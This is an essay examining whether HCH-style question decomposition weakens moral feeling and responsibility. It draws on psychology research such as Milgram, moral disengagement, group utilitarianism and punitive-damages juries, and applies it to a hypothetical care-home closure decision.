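A node might lose anger as well as pity. Small and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Small and Loewenstein in which people were angrier at a wrongdoer whose identity was already settled than at one who was still undetermined. They also punished the identified wrongdoer more, and their anger helped to explain why. B's subquestion is about what binds "a public body", and it is hard to be angry at a public body in general. If the subquestion named the council leader who signed the promise and now wants to break it, the same copy of Hugh might write a sharper answer.

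The finding comes from the same line of research as the one about Rokia, so it needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* notes that identifying victims can also reduce the help they receive when people can blame them for their situation. A letter from a resident who had been violent towards staff could make a node less inclined to protect the home than a general question would.

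### Is anyone to blame in Universe A?

Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) found a much larger effect of abstract wording on judgements of responsibility. Participants read about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including people's decisions. Some then judged whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible for their actions. Others read about Bill, an inhabitant who wants to be with his secretary and sets up a device that burns down his house with his wife and three children inside. According to Scott Kimbrough, 86% of the first group answered no, but 72% of the second said that Bill was fully responsible. If nobody in Universe A can be responsible, then neither can Bill, so the majority answers to the two questions are inconsistent.

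Joshua Knobe says the general question encourages theoretical reasoning, while the question about Bill encourages an emotional response. If that explains the difference, critics of HCH should fear something similar. B2 has to say when a public body may withdraw a promise because money is short. He might answer that it may do so whenever the need is serious enough, yet he would be outraged if he learned that this council means to do it to a man who gave up his flat because of its letter. Nobody in the tree would notice the inconsistency unless somebody also asked B2 about the man.

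The pattern seems fairly general. *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will* (2011) reports that, across studies, people tend to say that determinism undermines responsibility when the question is abstract, and that it doesn't when they consider a concrete case of wrongdoing. Experimental philosophy also has a better replication record than the research on identified victims. For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2018), 20 research teams repeated a representative sample of 40 studies and got the original result about 70% of the time.

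Whether feeling causes the difference is much less certain. Bill's case is upsetting, but it is also concrete, and it concerns a man who has already done something terrible, while the general question is about what is possible. Isolating the effect of feeling requires varying how upsetting a case is. Feltz and Cova (2014), in *Moral responsibility and free will*, combined experiments on this question and concluded that people's beliefs about free will are "largely robust to emotional reactions". Feltz explained in *Calling for unpublished studies about free will, moral responsibility, and affect* that they wanted studies that described determinism and manipulated feeling, so their result doesn't rule out that abstract wording has an effect in other ways.

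In a tree, the remedy would depend on why abstract wording alters B2's answer. If he feels less, a designer could try to restore the feeling. If he is thinking about public bodies in general and overlooks how such a rule would apply to any particular person, he needs an example to test the rule on, and the example need not move him. All of this assumes that wording affects judgments about promises as it affects judgments about responsibility in Universe A, which nobody has shown. Most people have much firmer views about promises than about determinism, and firm views may depend less on wording.

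### A film review in 200 characters

In the experiments so far, people read a short question or appeal written for them. A tree also breaks up existing material, such as the council's file. Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) is the closest test of what gets lost in that process.

An expert read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small tree of argument, supporting the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Other participants acted as judges, and each saw a single step without the rest of the argument or the review. A judge might see one subclaim, with up to 200 characters of quotation for it and up to 200 against, and then estimate how likely it was to be true. Ought counted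 a claim as true only if the judges accepted every step of its tree.

Ought analysed 49 of these trees, using 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the most favourable settings for combining judgements, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and other settings gave much worse results. At the setting Ought used to study the mistakes, the method rejected 12 true claims and accepted 9 false ones.

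In 6 of the 12 wrong rejections, ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to the mistake. Ought gives the example of a paragraph about a film in which a decent woman called Ruth puts up with one small cruelty after another. An old racist gives her trouble at the nursing home where she works, a man in a pickup truck revs his engine and fills the road with smoke, and a stranger in a bar gives away the end of her book. No single sentence says much about whether the film is good, but anyone who reads the whole paragraph can tell that the critic liked it. An expert who can quote only 200 characters has no suitable passage to prove this.

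Short quotations could also mislead. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. Quotations supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats", which suggested teenagers, though the critic meant immature adults. The evidence of their real age was scattered across a review of up to 5,000 characters, so no short passage was enough to correct the impression. Similarly, a resident might write "I'm sure the new place will be very nice" in the middle of a letter that makes it obvious she is terrified. A node that received only this sentence would report that she was content.

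Going from a critic's approval to a moral feeling relies on an analogy. Ought's judges had to recognise an attitude in a text, and nobody asked whether they shared it or felt anything. But recognising an attitude and having a moral feeling depend on similar evidence. A reader who can't tell from a fragment that a resident is frightened has no reason to feel sorry for her. The evidence that makes the closure seem like a betrayal may also be spread across a file, as the critic's approval is spread across his paragraph, with a promise on one page, a sold flat on another and a cheerful newsletter about "our family" on a third.

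The experiment can't show how much of the trouble came from splitting up the text. The experts' own mistakes contributed to 8 of the 12 wrong rejections, including some that also involved indirect evidence. The judges disagreed widely even about the same step. No group of ordinary judges read the whole review, so nobody knows how many of the 12 claims they would have got right. Ought expected larger trees to cope better with indirect evidence because they have room to discuss tone. That is plausible for Ruth's paragraph, where an expert could add a subclaim that the critic describes her troubles with sympathy. But the expert would need to have read the paragraph and noticed the sympathy, and in HCH that expert would have to be another node.

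### Then send everyone the letters

One reply is that a node need not work from fragments. With pointers, every copy of Hugh could open the council's whole file, or each subquestion could come with a page describing what closure would mean for one resident. If abstract subquestions are the problem, the people who write them could make them more concrete.

Whether people have time to read the whole case depends on how long each of them is given. The tree drawn earlier for the council has ten nodes, and reading all 12 letters takes Hugh 25 minutes. With 15 minutes each, none of the ten could finish the letters. With 40 minutes each, the tree's total working time would rise from two and a half hours to more than six and a half, and ten people would have read the same letters. With an eight-hour day each, the letters would take up only about 5% of the time, so it would be hard to object to reading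 them on those grounds. A single page of description would fit into 15 minutes, but somebody has to choose what goes on it, and the reader would depend on that choice as Ought's judges depended on the quotations.

Sending the whole case also reduces the isolation between nodes. Ought considered a judge contaminated if they had already seen other parts of the same argument, and excluded their judgement if they admitted this. A2's job is to find out which homes nearby have free places and what they cost. Once he has read the letters, he may count a doubtful place as unavailable because he doesn't want the residents to move. The top node would take his count as fact, so sympathy would affect the decision twice, first through A2's count and then through the top node's own judgement. A designer could limit this by sending the letters only to nodes that have to make a moral judgement, such as B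 and the top node.

The letters may also achieve little. The best evidence that particulars arouse feeling is the imagery exercise, after which a typical participant reported more distress than about 70% of those who had read the plain request, but more sympathy than only about 60%. If people reported their feelings honestly, this difference is real, but it came from a story or photograph combined with a deliberate effort of imagination, and it did not change donations. The famously large effect of identified victims on donations has more or less disappeared. Abstract wording can still change people's answers a great deal, as it did with Bill, but the evidence that feeling causes the change is weak. On present evidence, then, a copy of Hugh with an abstract subquestion probably feels somewhat less than he would with the letters in front of him, and this alone probably has little effect on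 his verdict.

Asking people to rate their feelings before they decide may do more than sending them the letters, and it takes much less time. In the study with the imagery exercise, Moche and colleagues had half the participants rate their feelings before naming a sum and the other half afterwards. Those who rated their feelings first offered $60 on average, and the others $46. They reported only slightly stronger distress and no more sympathy, so rating first seems to have made people give more weight to feelings they already had. In the hospital study, the same change of order raised the average from $35 to $49, although it made no reliable difference for people who had first considered a gift to one child. A tree could copy this by requiring each node to write a line about what it feels before it answers, which takes less than a minute and uses few of its 400 characters. But the line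 can only reflect what the node has read. A2 has read only about beds and prices, so he could truthfully write that he feels nothing.

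## Does someone who answers only a part feel responsible for the whole?

Even if A2 had read the letters and felt sorry for the residents, he might not have felt guilty, because he only counts beds. People feel guilty when they see a link between their own act and a bad outcome, and someone who estimates one quantity may not know there is an outcome.

Suppose A2 reports eight free places nearby without checking whether those homes take people in wheelchairs. The top node reads that there are plenty of places and recommends the closure partly for that reason, and three residents end up 40 miles from everyone they know. A council officer who had made this mistake would probably feel terrible, and dreading that feeling might have made her phone the homes first. But A2's question doesn't mention that anyone is going to move. He can still dislike giving a careless answer, but because of his standards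 for his own work rather than concern for the residents.

A2 isn't wrong to be calm, since he has done nothing that he could know was harmful. But if most of the nodes are in his position, a decision that would trouble anyone who made it alone troubles hardly anybody. This lack of guilt could also affect the verdict. Most people would probably feel guiltier about closing a home, which does something to its residents, than about not funding screening, which only fails to help the patients. If so, the absence of guilt weakens the case for the home more than the case for screening.

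Nobody seems to have measured guilt in people who answer subquestions. The closest evidence comes from people who did a small part of something harmful and knew what it was for.

### Someone else at the switch

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale, an experimenter told the participant to give another man stronger and stronger electric shocks as part of a learning test. The shocks were fake and the man was acting, but the participant didn't know that. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reports that 26 of 40 participants went all the way to the highest shock. Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* describes a later version in which the participant only ran the test while somebody else gave the shocks. There, 37 of 40 carried on to the end, and they said the responsibility belonged to the man at the switch.

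The rise from 65% to 93% fits the idea that people feel less responsible when somebody else performs the final act. But these participants also watched another apparently ordinary person keep pressing the switches, which may have influenced them. It also wasn't obvious that refusing to run the test would have saved the victim.

People can also go along with something they think is wrong. Milgram, quoted in Blass's (1999) review of the research, says many participants felt they ought not to go on but couldn't act on this conviction. A node that felt this way could do better, because its only action is to write an answer. If someone asked it whether the closure was right, it could say no. But nobody asks A2 that. His question was about prices, so he would have to object to the plan without being asked.

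*Working Toward the Experimenter* explains Milgram's results by arguing that participants identified with the experimenter and wanted to help him reach his goal, rather than handing over responsibility to him. A copy of Hugh might do the same. If he thinks HCH is a good way to answer hard questions, he may feel thoroughly responsible for the accuracy of his estimate, but not for the whole answer.

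### The guard who strapped down the legs

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people avoid condemning themselves for harm they would normally think wrong. *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) describes two that are relevant to divided work. People can displace responsibility onto someone else, such as whoever gave the order, or diffuse it among so many people that nobody has much.

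Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, compared three groups of prison staff in the southern United States: execution teams, support teams that comfort the families involved, and guards who had no part in executions. According to La Nación, the researchers held 246 interviews and asked staff how far they agreed with 19 statements, such as that murderers have lost the right to life. The execution teams were the most willing to justify the killing, deny responsibility for it and see the prisoners as less than human. The support teams rejected such ideas even more firmly than the uninvolved guards did.

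In *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, Bandura describes how execution teams divide the work. One officer straps down the left leg and another the right. Two more each strap down an arm and one side of the torso, and a fifth straps the head. A guard at San Quentin prison in California had strapped down prisoners' legs in 126 executions. "I never pulled the trigger," he said. "I wasn't the executioner." Bandura thinks splitting the task this way builds a low sense of personal responsibility into the system, although the officers take their own small jobs very seriously.

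The guard's job was as narrow as a node's, but he knew what the straps were for, so unlike A2, he had guilt to avoid. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that disengagement was stronger the closer staff were to the execution, the opposite of what we would expect if it came simply from distance. In the tree, the person at the top node therefore has the most reason to look for excuses, because they know what would happen to the residents.

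The study can't show that dividing the work changed anyone's attitudes, because people who were already comfortable with executions may have been more willing to join the teams. Bandura does say that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, but he attributes this to sympathy for the victims' families rather than to the division of work. The staff spent their time listening to the families describe the murders, which he says made them more willing to accept harm to someone else. The same could happen to a node that read letters from the families of patients who died because they were diagnosed late.

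Having only a small part in a task does not always keep people calm. Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers* quotes a staff member from the execution building, where jobs include guarding the doors and escorting the victim's family. "You try to block out what happened, but you can't," he said. Other officers said they stopped thinking about the execution once they left the prison.

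### Deciding together

People can also share responsibility when each of them considers the whole question. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* (El Zein and Bahrami, 2020) tested whether people join groups partly to protect themselves when things turn out badly. It found that people who made economic decisions with others were less affected by the regret they expected to feel.

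If the same is true of guilt, groups should find it easier than individuals to approve of harm. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) reports something like this. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), gives a fuller account of the experiment, in which 73 people in Munich worked in groups of four or five. Each person first read 16 stories alone, with 90 seconds for each. In every story the main character broke a moral rule for the sake of a greater benefit, and participants rated how acceptable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. Some stories were about killing, but others were closer to a council's business, such as one in which somebody lies to raise money for people in need. The groups then discussed eight of the stories for three minutes each and agreed on a rating for each one. Afterwards, everyone rated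 all 16 alone again.

The groups gave an average rating of 4.25, while the same people had averaged about 4.0 when rating those stories alone. When they rated the stories alone again afterwards, they returned to roughly their original ratings, as if they had agreed to a verdict they didn't quite believe. In a second experiment, 70 people did much the same over Zoom. Their average rating was 3.87 alone, 4.11 together and 4.01 alone again, though the difference between 4.11 and 4.01 could have been chance. The increase in groups was small, about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but it appeared in both experiments.

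Keshmirian and her colleagues think that being in a group reduces the stress of approving of a broken rule. They measured anxiety in the second experiment, and people were less anxious after the group discussion than after their first private ratings. But people were least anxious after the second private round, when their approval ratings were not reliably higher than at the start. If lower stress were enough to make people approve of breaking the rule, their approval should have been higher in that round too. Keshmirian suggests that the calm had carried over from the discussion, but doesn't explain why it had no effect. The researchers also hadn't registered the stress explanation as a hypothesis before collecting data.

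Later studies disagree about whether there is anything to explain. In *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, groups cared more about consequences than individuals did, but were no less concerned about norms and no less reluctant to act. That would make a group more aggregative without making it more detached. Germar, in *Compromising on Moral Issues*, reports two preregistered studies in which groups didn't become more utilitarian at all. They found both options more acceptable than their members had before, and neither option as strongly required, which looks like a compromise. (Similar experiments now exist for groups of language models, including *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025).)

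### Copies who never meet

What happens in these groups probably depends on people talking to each other. HCH nodes working on different subquestions never do, so they can't reassure one another or agree to something for the sake of peace. But they know that others are working on the same problem, and that might be enough to make each of them feel less responsible.

However, the other people in the tree are all copies of Hugh. In a team of strangers, someone who does his part carelessly can hope that a more conscientious colleague will catch the mistake. Hugh knows that nobody in the tree is more conscientious than he is. If he decides that his part is too small to matter, he should expect the copies working on the other parts to decide the same about theirs. Someone who thought of this would have more reason to take care in a tree than in a team of strangers, but it is unclear whether many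 people would think of it in 15 minutes.

Whoever asks a node a question can also say what the answer is for. A2's question could read: "Which homes nearby have free places, and what do they cost? The council may close a home for 12 disabled adults, who would then have to move." That is about 140 characters, within Ought's limit of 400. The second sentence gives A2 a reason to check for wheelchair access, though it could also bias his count, as reading the letters might.

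Knowing the stakes may also change how people reason. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, tested the idea that people save effort by following simple rules when little is at stake and think harder when a lot is. Two hundred people each read one of two stories. In one, a doctor faces a queue of ten patients, and the first in line is never the sickest. The patients' conditions are mild to moderate in the low-stakes version and moderate to severe in the high-stakes version. In the other story, a stranger offers a man called Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint his ten neighbours' front doors blue without asking them. Participants gave separate ratings, from 1 to 7, of how acceptable it would be to follow the usual rule and to break it.

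| Decision | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line (follows the rule) | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first (breaks it) | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away (follows the rule) | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Accept the offer (breaks it) | 4.4 | 5.3 |

Wu and colleagues inferred effort from the answers, and people might approve of breaking a rule for $5 million without thinking any harder. But if the inference is right, a node that believes little depends on its answer will apply whatever simple rule comes to mind first. B's rule is probably that a public body should keep its promises, so not knowing the stakes could help the residents. If B learned how many lives the screening would save, he might be readier to make an exception.

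Thinking harder needn't mean adding up benefits, though. When the stranger offered $5 million, a distinct group of participants said that Hank should give about half of it to his neighbours, as if they had imagined what the neighbours would agree to. A node that thought this hard about the home might ask what the residents would accept in return for moving, which nobody in the tree drawn earlier asks.

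Three language models gave mixed results on the same stories. GPT-4's ratings of the doctor's choices changed with the stakes much as people's did, but it always chose the first in line when asked whom the doctor should treat first. GPT-3.5's ratings showed no reliable change, and Mixtral's changed on only one of the four questions. Newer models have replaced all three.

### The copy who signs

It may not matter that A2 feels no responsibility, as long as the top node does. A minister relies on officials who estimate costs, and nobody expects each of them to feel responsible for her decisions. In HCH, it is clear who gave the verdict. That is better than in a prison, where a guard can shift responsibility to the jury and the jurors can shift it to the courts.

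The jurors also made the decision themselves, but Bandura describes how they avoided feeling responsible for it. Jurors in capital cases tend to think that the sentencing instructions forced their decision. They also expect the appeal judges to have the final say, and doubt that the execution will ever happen. Hugh has similar excuses. Once A, B and C have replied, the verdict may seem to follow from their answers rather than from his choice. He also doesn't close the home himself; the council does, after reading what he wrote. If he is producing training examples, there may be no council, only a model that will advise on closures he never hears about. A councillor who takes the model's advice can say that she relied on the best available analysis.

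Suppose Hugh ignores these excuses and accepts that the verdict is his. He reads A's summary: "Most would be distressed for some months. One or two of the frailest might not survive the move." That is enough to feel guilty about. Summarising may weaken guilt less than empathy, because Hugh can know that he is about to break a promise to a man without picturing the man's room. However, one member of an execution team told the researchers that getting to know the inmates made the work very stressful, and that he could do it as long as he didn't know them. If most people are like him, Hugh will find it easier to recommend the closure after reading A's summary than after reading the letters.

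Bandura also reports a retiring prison warden's view that there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to decide who carried them out. Hugh can't move the residents out himself, but a designer could ask him to write his verdict as a letter to them instead of a report to the council. "You will have to leave" is probably harder to write than "the home should close", though nobody seems to have tested whether having to write it changes people's conclusions.

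## Does combining the answers favour what can be counted?

Hugh has to combine three answers of different kinds before he can write to anyone. C has sent him the number of early deaths that screening would prevent, A has described the residents' distress, and B has given an opinion on how strongly the promise binds. C's number means the same to Hugh as it did to C, but A's description may not mean the same to Hugh as it did to A, because A had to put his feeling into words and Hugh has to judge from those words how much it should count. If some of that feeling is lost at that step, the verdict could shift towards screening even in a tree where every node felt as much as a councillor would.

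### A step or a straight line

People can judge how much something is worth by how they feel about it or by calculating. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) compared these methods in *Music, pandas, and muggers*. People who relied on feeling cared a lot about whether there was something or nothing, but little about how much of it there was. When people calculated, the value they gave rose more steadily with the amount.

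On this account, someone who goes by feeling would be about as sorry to close a home for six people as a home for 12, and about as pleased to prevent 15 early deaths as 30. Calculation gives more weight to numbers, so a tree that calculates more than a councillor does would tend to rely more on adding up benefits and harms across people. That isn't obviously a fault, since a councillor who would feel no worse about closing a home for 120 people than a home for 12 is overlooking a difference that matters, and the tree would take it into account.

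The effect is probably smaller than the picture of a step suggests. In 2021 Feldman and Tam repeated the experiment that compared receiving music books with receiving cash. As the theory predicts, the value of the gift mattered less when it was music books, but this difference accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 2% in the original. FORRT's catalogue of replications records the result as mixed in its entry *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*. *Models of Affective Decision Making* gives the general idea some support. Its model, which predicted people's choices from their feelings, did better than existing models based on value. Each further increase in an outcome changed the feelings less.

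The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks concern can even fall as the number of victims rises. In his model, people pay closer attention to a single person and picture that person more vividly, so they feel more and help more. *Compassion Fade* reports four studies in which feelings about a charitable cause were strongest for one person in need and began to weaken at two. Donations fell along with the feelings. The feelings that weakened were positive ones, and pity or indignation may behave differently. However, *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* describes an analysis of news and social media in which fear and anger were more common in texts that mentioned fewer deaths.

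*Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* gives the example of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old refugee who drowned in 2015. After newspapers printed photographs of his body, daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold. The drowning of 700 refugees the following May got much less attention. But by then the public had seen months of similar news. The experiments in *The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no reliable advantage for one victim over many.

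If Slovic is right, giving each resident's letter to a different copy of Hugh has a further advantage, because no copy has to feel 12 times as much for 12 residents as for one. But A, who collects their reports, then has to combine them by arithmetic. To be fair to the patients, the tree should also ask 30 copies to imagine one patient each. The copies would together feel more than a council would, but the tree might still reach its verdict by adding up their reports.

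### Taking a judgement apart

Splitting a question into parts may also change what people think about the whole. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences for brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a second experiment, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither.

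Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, while evaluating many attributes makes the options look more alike. An HCH tree involves both analysing reasons and evaluating many attributes. Hugh can give a reason its own branch only if he can name it. The price of beds would get one, but something about the way the residents have grown old together might not.

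Choosing jam is very different from a council's decision about closing homes, and nobody has a panel of experts on closing homes to check the answers against. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a change of attitude after listing reasons doesn't show that listing them did harm, since the new attitude could be better informed. For public decisions, people usually want officials to list their reasons, partly because it exposes bad ones. If evaluating many attributes only made the options look alike, it would make Hugh more indifferent between them. It would favour the larger total only if it weakened the effect of A's and B's opinions more than that of C's number.

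Combining the answers may favour what can be counted, because it lets people compare numbers. *Read the Sequences*, a collection of essays, describes an experiment by Hsee on two second-hand music dictionaries. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries, and Dictionary B had 20,000 but a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered $24 on average for A and $20 for B. People who saw both offered $19 for A and $27 for B. Most people can't tell whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary until they have another to compare with that one, but they can see at once that a torn cover is bad.

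C may similarly have no idea whether preventing 30 early deaths is a good result for the money. The top node will find that figure easier to use because they see it beside the much smaller health benefit of keeping the home open. This isn't necessarily a bias, since comparing the dictionaries led people to the more useful book. A related theory holds that comparing options side by side makes people exaggerate how much a difference in quantity will matter to them. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021) repeated two experiments on this and found mixed support. In one, people who compared copying 25 words with copying 10 did not consistently overestimate how much the difference would affect their happiness.

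### Thirty-six against thirty

A small loss at each level of a tree can change the verdict. Suppose, using invented figures, that screening would produce 30 years of healthy life and keeping the home open would produce 6, because moving would damage some residents' health. Someone who read the whole case would also give weight to the promise and the residents' distress. If she counted these as equal to another 30 years, keeping the home open would come out ahead, 36 to 30.

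Now suppose that each level of the tree passes on 90% of this extra weight, while the health units pass up intact.

```
total for the home after k levels = 6 + 30 × 0.9^k
```

| Levels passed | Promise and distress | Total for the home | Total for screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 36 | 30 |
| 1 | 27 | 33 | 30 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 30.3 | 30 |
| 3 | 21.9 | 27.9 | 30 |

Weight can be lost without anyone in this tree making a noticeable mistake. Writing "very upset" where the answer from below had "distraught" might lose a tenth of it. If that happens at each level, the home narrowly stays open in the tree drawn earlier, where an answer from the bottom goes up two levels. With one more level, it would close. In a tree where answers go up ten levels, each level would have to keep nearly 98% of the weight for the home to stay open.

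This result occurs only because the two kinds of weight fade at different rates. If the health units also lost a tenth at each level, the home would stay ahead however many levels the tree had. Numbers can also change on the way up. C1 might write "about 30, but possibly as few as 10", and C might shorten this to "about 30", which would make the case for screening look stronger than it is.

The weight given to feelings could also grow as answers pass up the tree. Suppose the careful reader would give the promise and the distress a weight of only 20, so the home should lose 26 to 30. If people at each level exaggerate that weight by 10%, it becomes 22 and then 24.2. After two levels the home wins 30.2 to 30, and this time the answer is wrong because it gives the promise and the distress too much weight.

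Rules may be passed up the tree as accurately as numbers. "The council must not break this promise" is short and exact, so a copy can repeat it word for word. In a tree of copies of the official who keeps promises without feeling anything, that sentence would reach the top unchanged. The information most easily lost is probably anything that comes in degrees and is hard to put into words, such as how badly a move would hurt someone. So combining the answers might favour a strict rule over the residents' distress, just as it might favour a health statistic.

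A critic of aggregation would say that the careful reader in this example went wrong before anything faded, when she turned a promise to 12 people into 30 years of other people's health. On the critic's view, a promise isn't something to add to one side of a sum. It may rule out closing the home until the residents release the council from it, or until something far more serious is at stake. The critic should worry less about HCH losing a tenth per level than about the form of the top node's task, because a person who receives two numbers and a paragraph will be tempted to turn the paragraph into a third number.

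### Asking a hundred copies

A designer might try to correct the loss by asking 100 copies of Hugh how much weight the promise and the distress deserve, then averaging their answers. Averaging reduces errors that differ from copy to copy, because estimates that are too high offset ones that are too low, but it doesn't reduce an error that every copy shares.

Suppose the right weight is 30, but the copies all read the same thin summary, and their answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 10. The home wins whenever the weight is above 24, so it should win here. A single copy would give a figure above 24 about 42% of the time. If the answers of 100 copies vary independently around 22, their average has a standard deviation of only 1 and would exceed 24 about 2% of the time. Averaging 100 copies therefore raises the chance of a wrong verdict from about 58% to about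 98%.

In the ideal version of HCH, averaging the answers may not even remove random error. Copies who start in the same state and read the same words should write the same answer, so 100 of them would give Hugh no more than one does. Giving them different things to read would help more. One could read the letters, another the minutes of the meeting where the council made its promise, and a third the accounts of a home that closed elsewhere. That would reduce errors from relying on one summary, but not errors from gaps in Hugh's own experience.

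### Outrage from zero to six

Each person in the tree could report their feelings separately, rather than rely on the wording of their answer to convey them. Hugh would then receive B's opinion on the promise and a note of how angry B became while working on it. This would help only if the people who write such reports and the people who read them understand them in roughly the same way.

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) tested something close to this in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) gives a plainer account of the same study. American juries sometimes order a company to pay punitive damages, a sum meant to punish it, on top of what it pays to compensate the victim. These awards vary enormously. To find out why, the researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and showed each of them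 ten cases in which a customer had sued a firm over an injury. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was and a second rated how severely it deserved punishment, both from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in dollars.

The participants never met, so to estimate what juries would decide, the researchers drew 12 answers at random for each case and took the median as the verdict. They then repeated this with fresh draws and measured the correlation between the sets of verdicts, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

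| What the simulated juries decided | Correlation, 12 people per jury | Correlation, 30 people per jury |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Men and women, rich and poor, and black, white and Hispanic participants ranked the cases in almost the same order when they rated punishment, but they agreed far less when they set awards in dollars. For one case against a large firm, the simulated juries' awards ran from $500,000 to $15 million, even without the most extreme 5%. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages* describes later experiments with more than 600 mock juries and 8,000 people that found the same mixture of shared judgements and erratic awards.

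Sunstein and colleagues blame the dollar scale. It starts at zero and has no upper limit, and nobody tells jurors what amount would be a moderate punishment, so each juror has to invent a reference point. B would have the same problem if Hugh asked him how many health units the promise was worth. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, argue that the dollar figures people give in such situations express an attitude rather than an economic preference. B's "30" might likewise be his way of saying "a lot", and Hugh would then compare it with years of life as if B had measured it.

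Copies of one person may invent similar reference points, so they would probably disagree less than strangers do. Even so, the results favour asking for a rating, because simulated juries' punishment ratings predicted the typical dollar award of all the participants better (a correlation of 0.77) than simulated juries' dollar awards did (0.69). Sunstein and colleagues suggest that juries could give ratings for courts to convert into money with a fixed formula. A tree could do the same, using a table drawn up by people who had studied a few closures at length. The critic of aggregation would reject the table, but she could still use the ratings as a warning that something was wrong.

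A rating is also easier to pass on unchanged than a description, since "Anger: 5 out of 6" can go straight to the top without anyone rewording it. In the invented example, if the weight fades only when B turns his feeling into a rating, the home wins by 33 to 30 however many levels there are.

People tend to rate a case towards the middle of the scale when they see it by itself. Participants judged their first case this way, but this matters especially for HCH, where nearly every node sees its case by itself. B might give the broken promise a 4 and a trivial one a 3. Sunstein and colleagues found this tendency far less important than the problem with dollars, but it would make serious wrongs look milder than they are.

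The feeling itself also depends on what people compare a case with. Sunstein (2024) points out in *The outrage heuristic* that outrage is specific to a category, so people who rely on it can produce a pattern of verdicts that they would reject if they saw the verdicts together. A will compare this move with other moves, and B will compare this broken promise with other broken promises, so a 5 from A needn't mean the same as a 5 from B.

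Both problems might ease if nodes ranked the case against a few standard examples instead of rating it from scratch, another reform that Sunstein and colleagues propose for juries. For B, the examples might range from a library that cuts its promised opening hours to a hospital that abandons a patient halfway through treatment. Ranking would suit the way feelings seem to work. *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* argues that feelings rank things better than they measure the distance between them, and that this helps explain why they respond so little to numbers.

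However, an order is hard to combine with a count. If 12 copies have each read a letter and each reports 5 out of 6 for distress, A has to decide what to tell Hugh. The average is 5, as it would be for a home with one resident, so it doesn't show how many people are distressed. The total of 60 does reflect the number of people, but it treats their distress as something that can be added up.

All the stories were about dangerous products, and Sunstein and colleagues expect that groups might differ more over matters such as discrimination. Exxon paid for the study and had no responsibility for its conclusions, but a large company has an interest in showing that juries award punitive damages erratically. People can also agree about how outrageous an act is and still be wrong.

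### Two reports of the same letter

A report of feeling adds nothing if Hugh has already counted the facts that caused it. In the version of the example where the home should lose by 26 to 30, A describes the residents' distress and says that reading about it made him very sad. Hugh already includes the distress in the weight of 20. If he gives A's sadness another 5 points, the home wins by 31 to 30 because he has counted the same distress twice. The error grows if A and B both read the same letter and both report being upset by it.

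A designer could ask each node to name what caused the feeling and say whether the rest of the answer already covers it. Hugh would then know to add something for "Anger 5, nearly all from the fourth letter, which I had no room to describe", but not for "Sadness 5, for the reasons above".

Naming the cause of a feeling may also filter out moods unrelated to the case. As Kim, Park and Schwarz (2010) explain, consumers tend to judge a product more favourably when they are happy, because they ask themselves how they feel about it and mistake their mood for a response to the product. The effect disappears when something draws their attention to the source of the mood. If Hugh was gloomy when he was copied, averaging his copies' reports would not remove the gloom, but a copy who asked why he felt low might discount it.

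Emotional reports also give copies a way to influence the verdict. A copy who has read a terrible letter and knows that feelings weaken as they are passed up the tree might write 6 when he means 5. The copy above him, who would have done the same, might read the 6 as a 5, and the two adjustments would cancel. But if only one of them adjusts, the number will be misread, and neither can check with the other without using another subquestion.

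People can also inflame each other without meaning to. Sunstein describes an experiment in which about 3,000 people rated cases privately from 0 to 8, then agreed on verdicts in groups of six. Groups with a median private rating of 4 or above reached verdicts harsher than that median, and groups with a lower median reached more lenient ones. In a case about a man who nearly drowned because his yacht was badly built, the typical individual award was $450,000 and the typical group award was $1 million. Nodes don't argue as jurors do, so a tree may not behave like this. If it did, strong feelings would grow and mild ones would shrink as they moved up the tree, and the example's steady 10% would be wrong for both.

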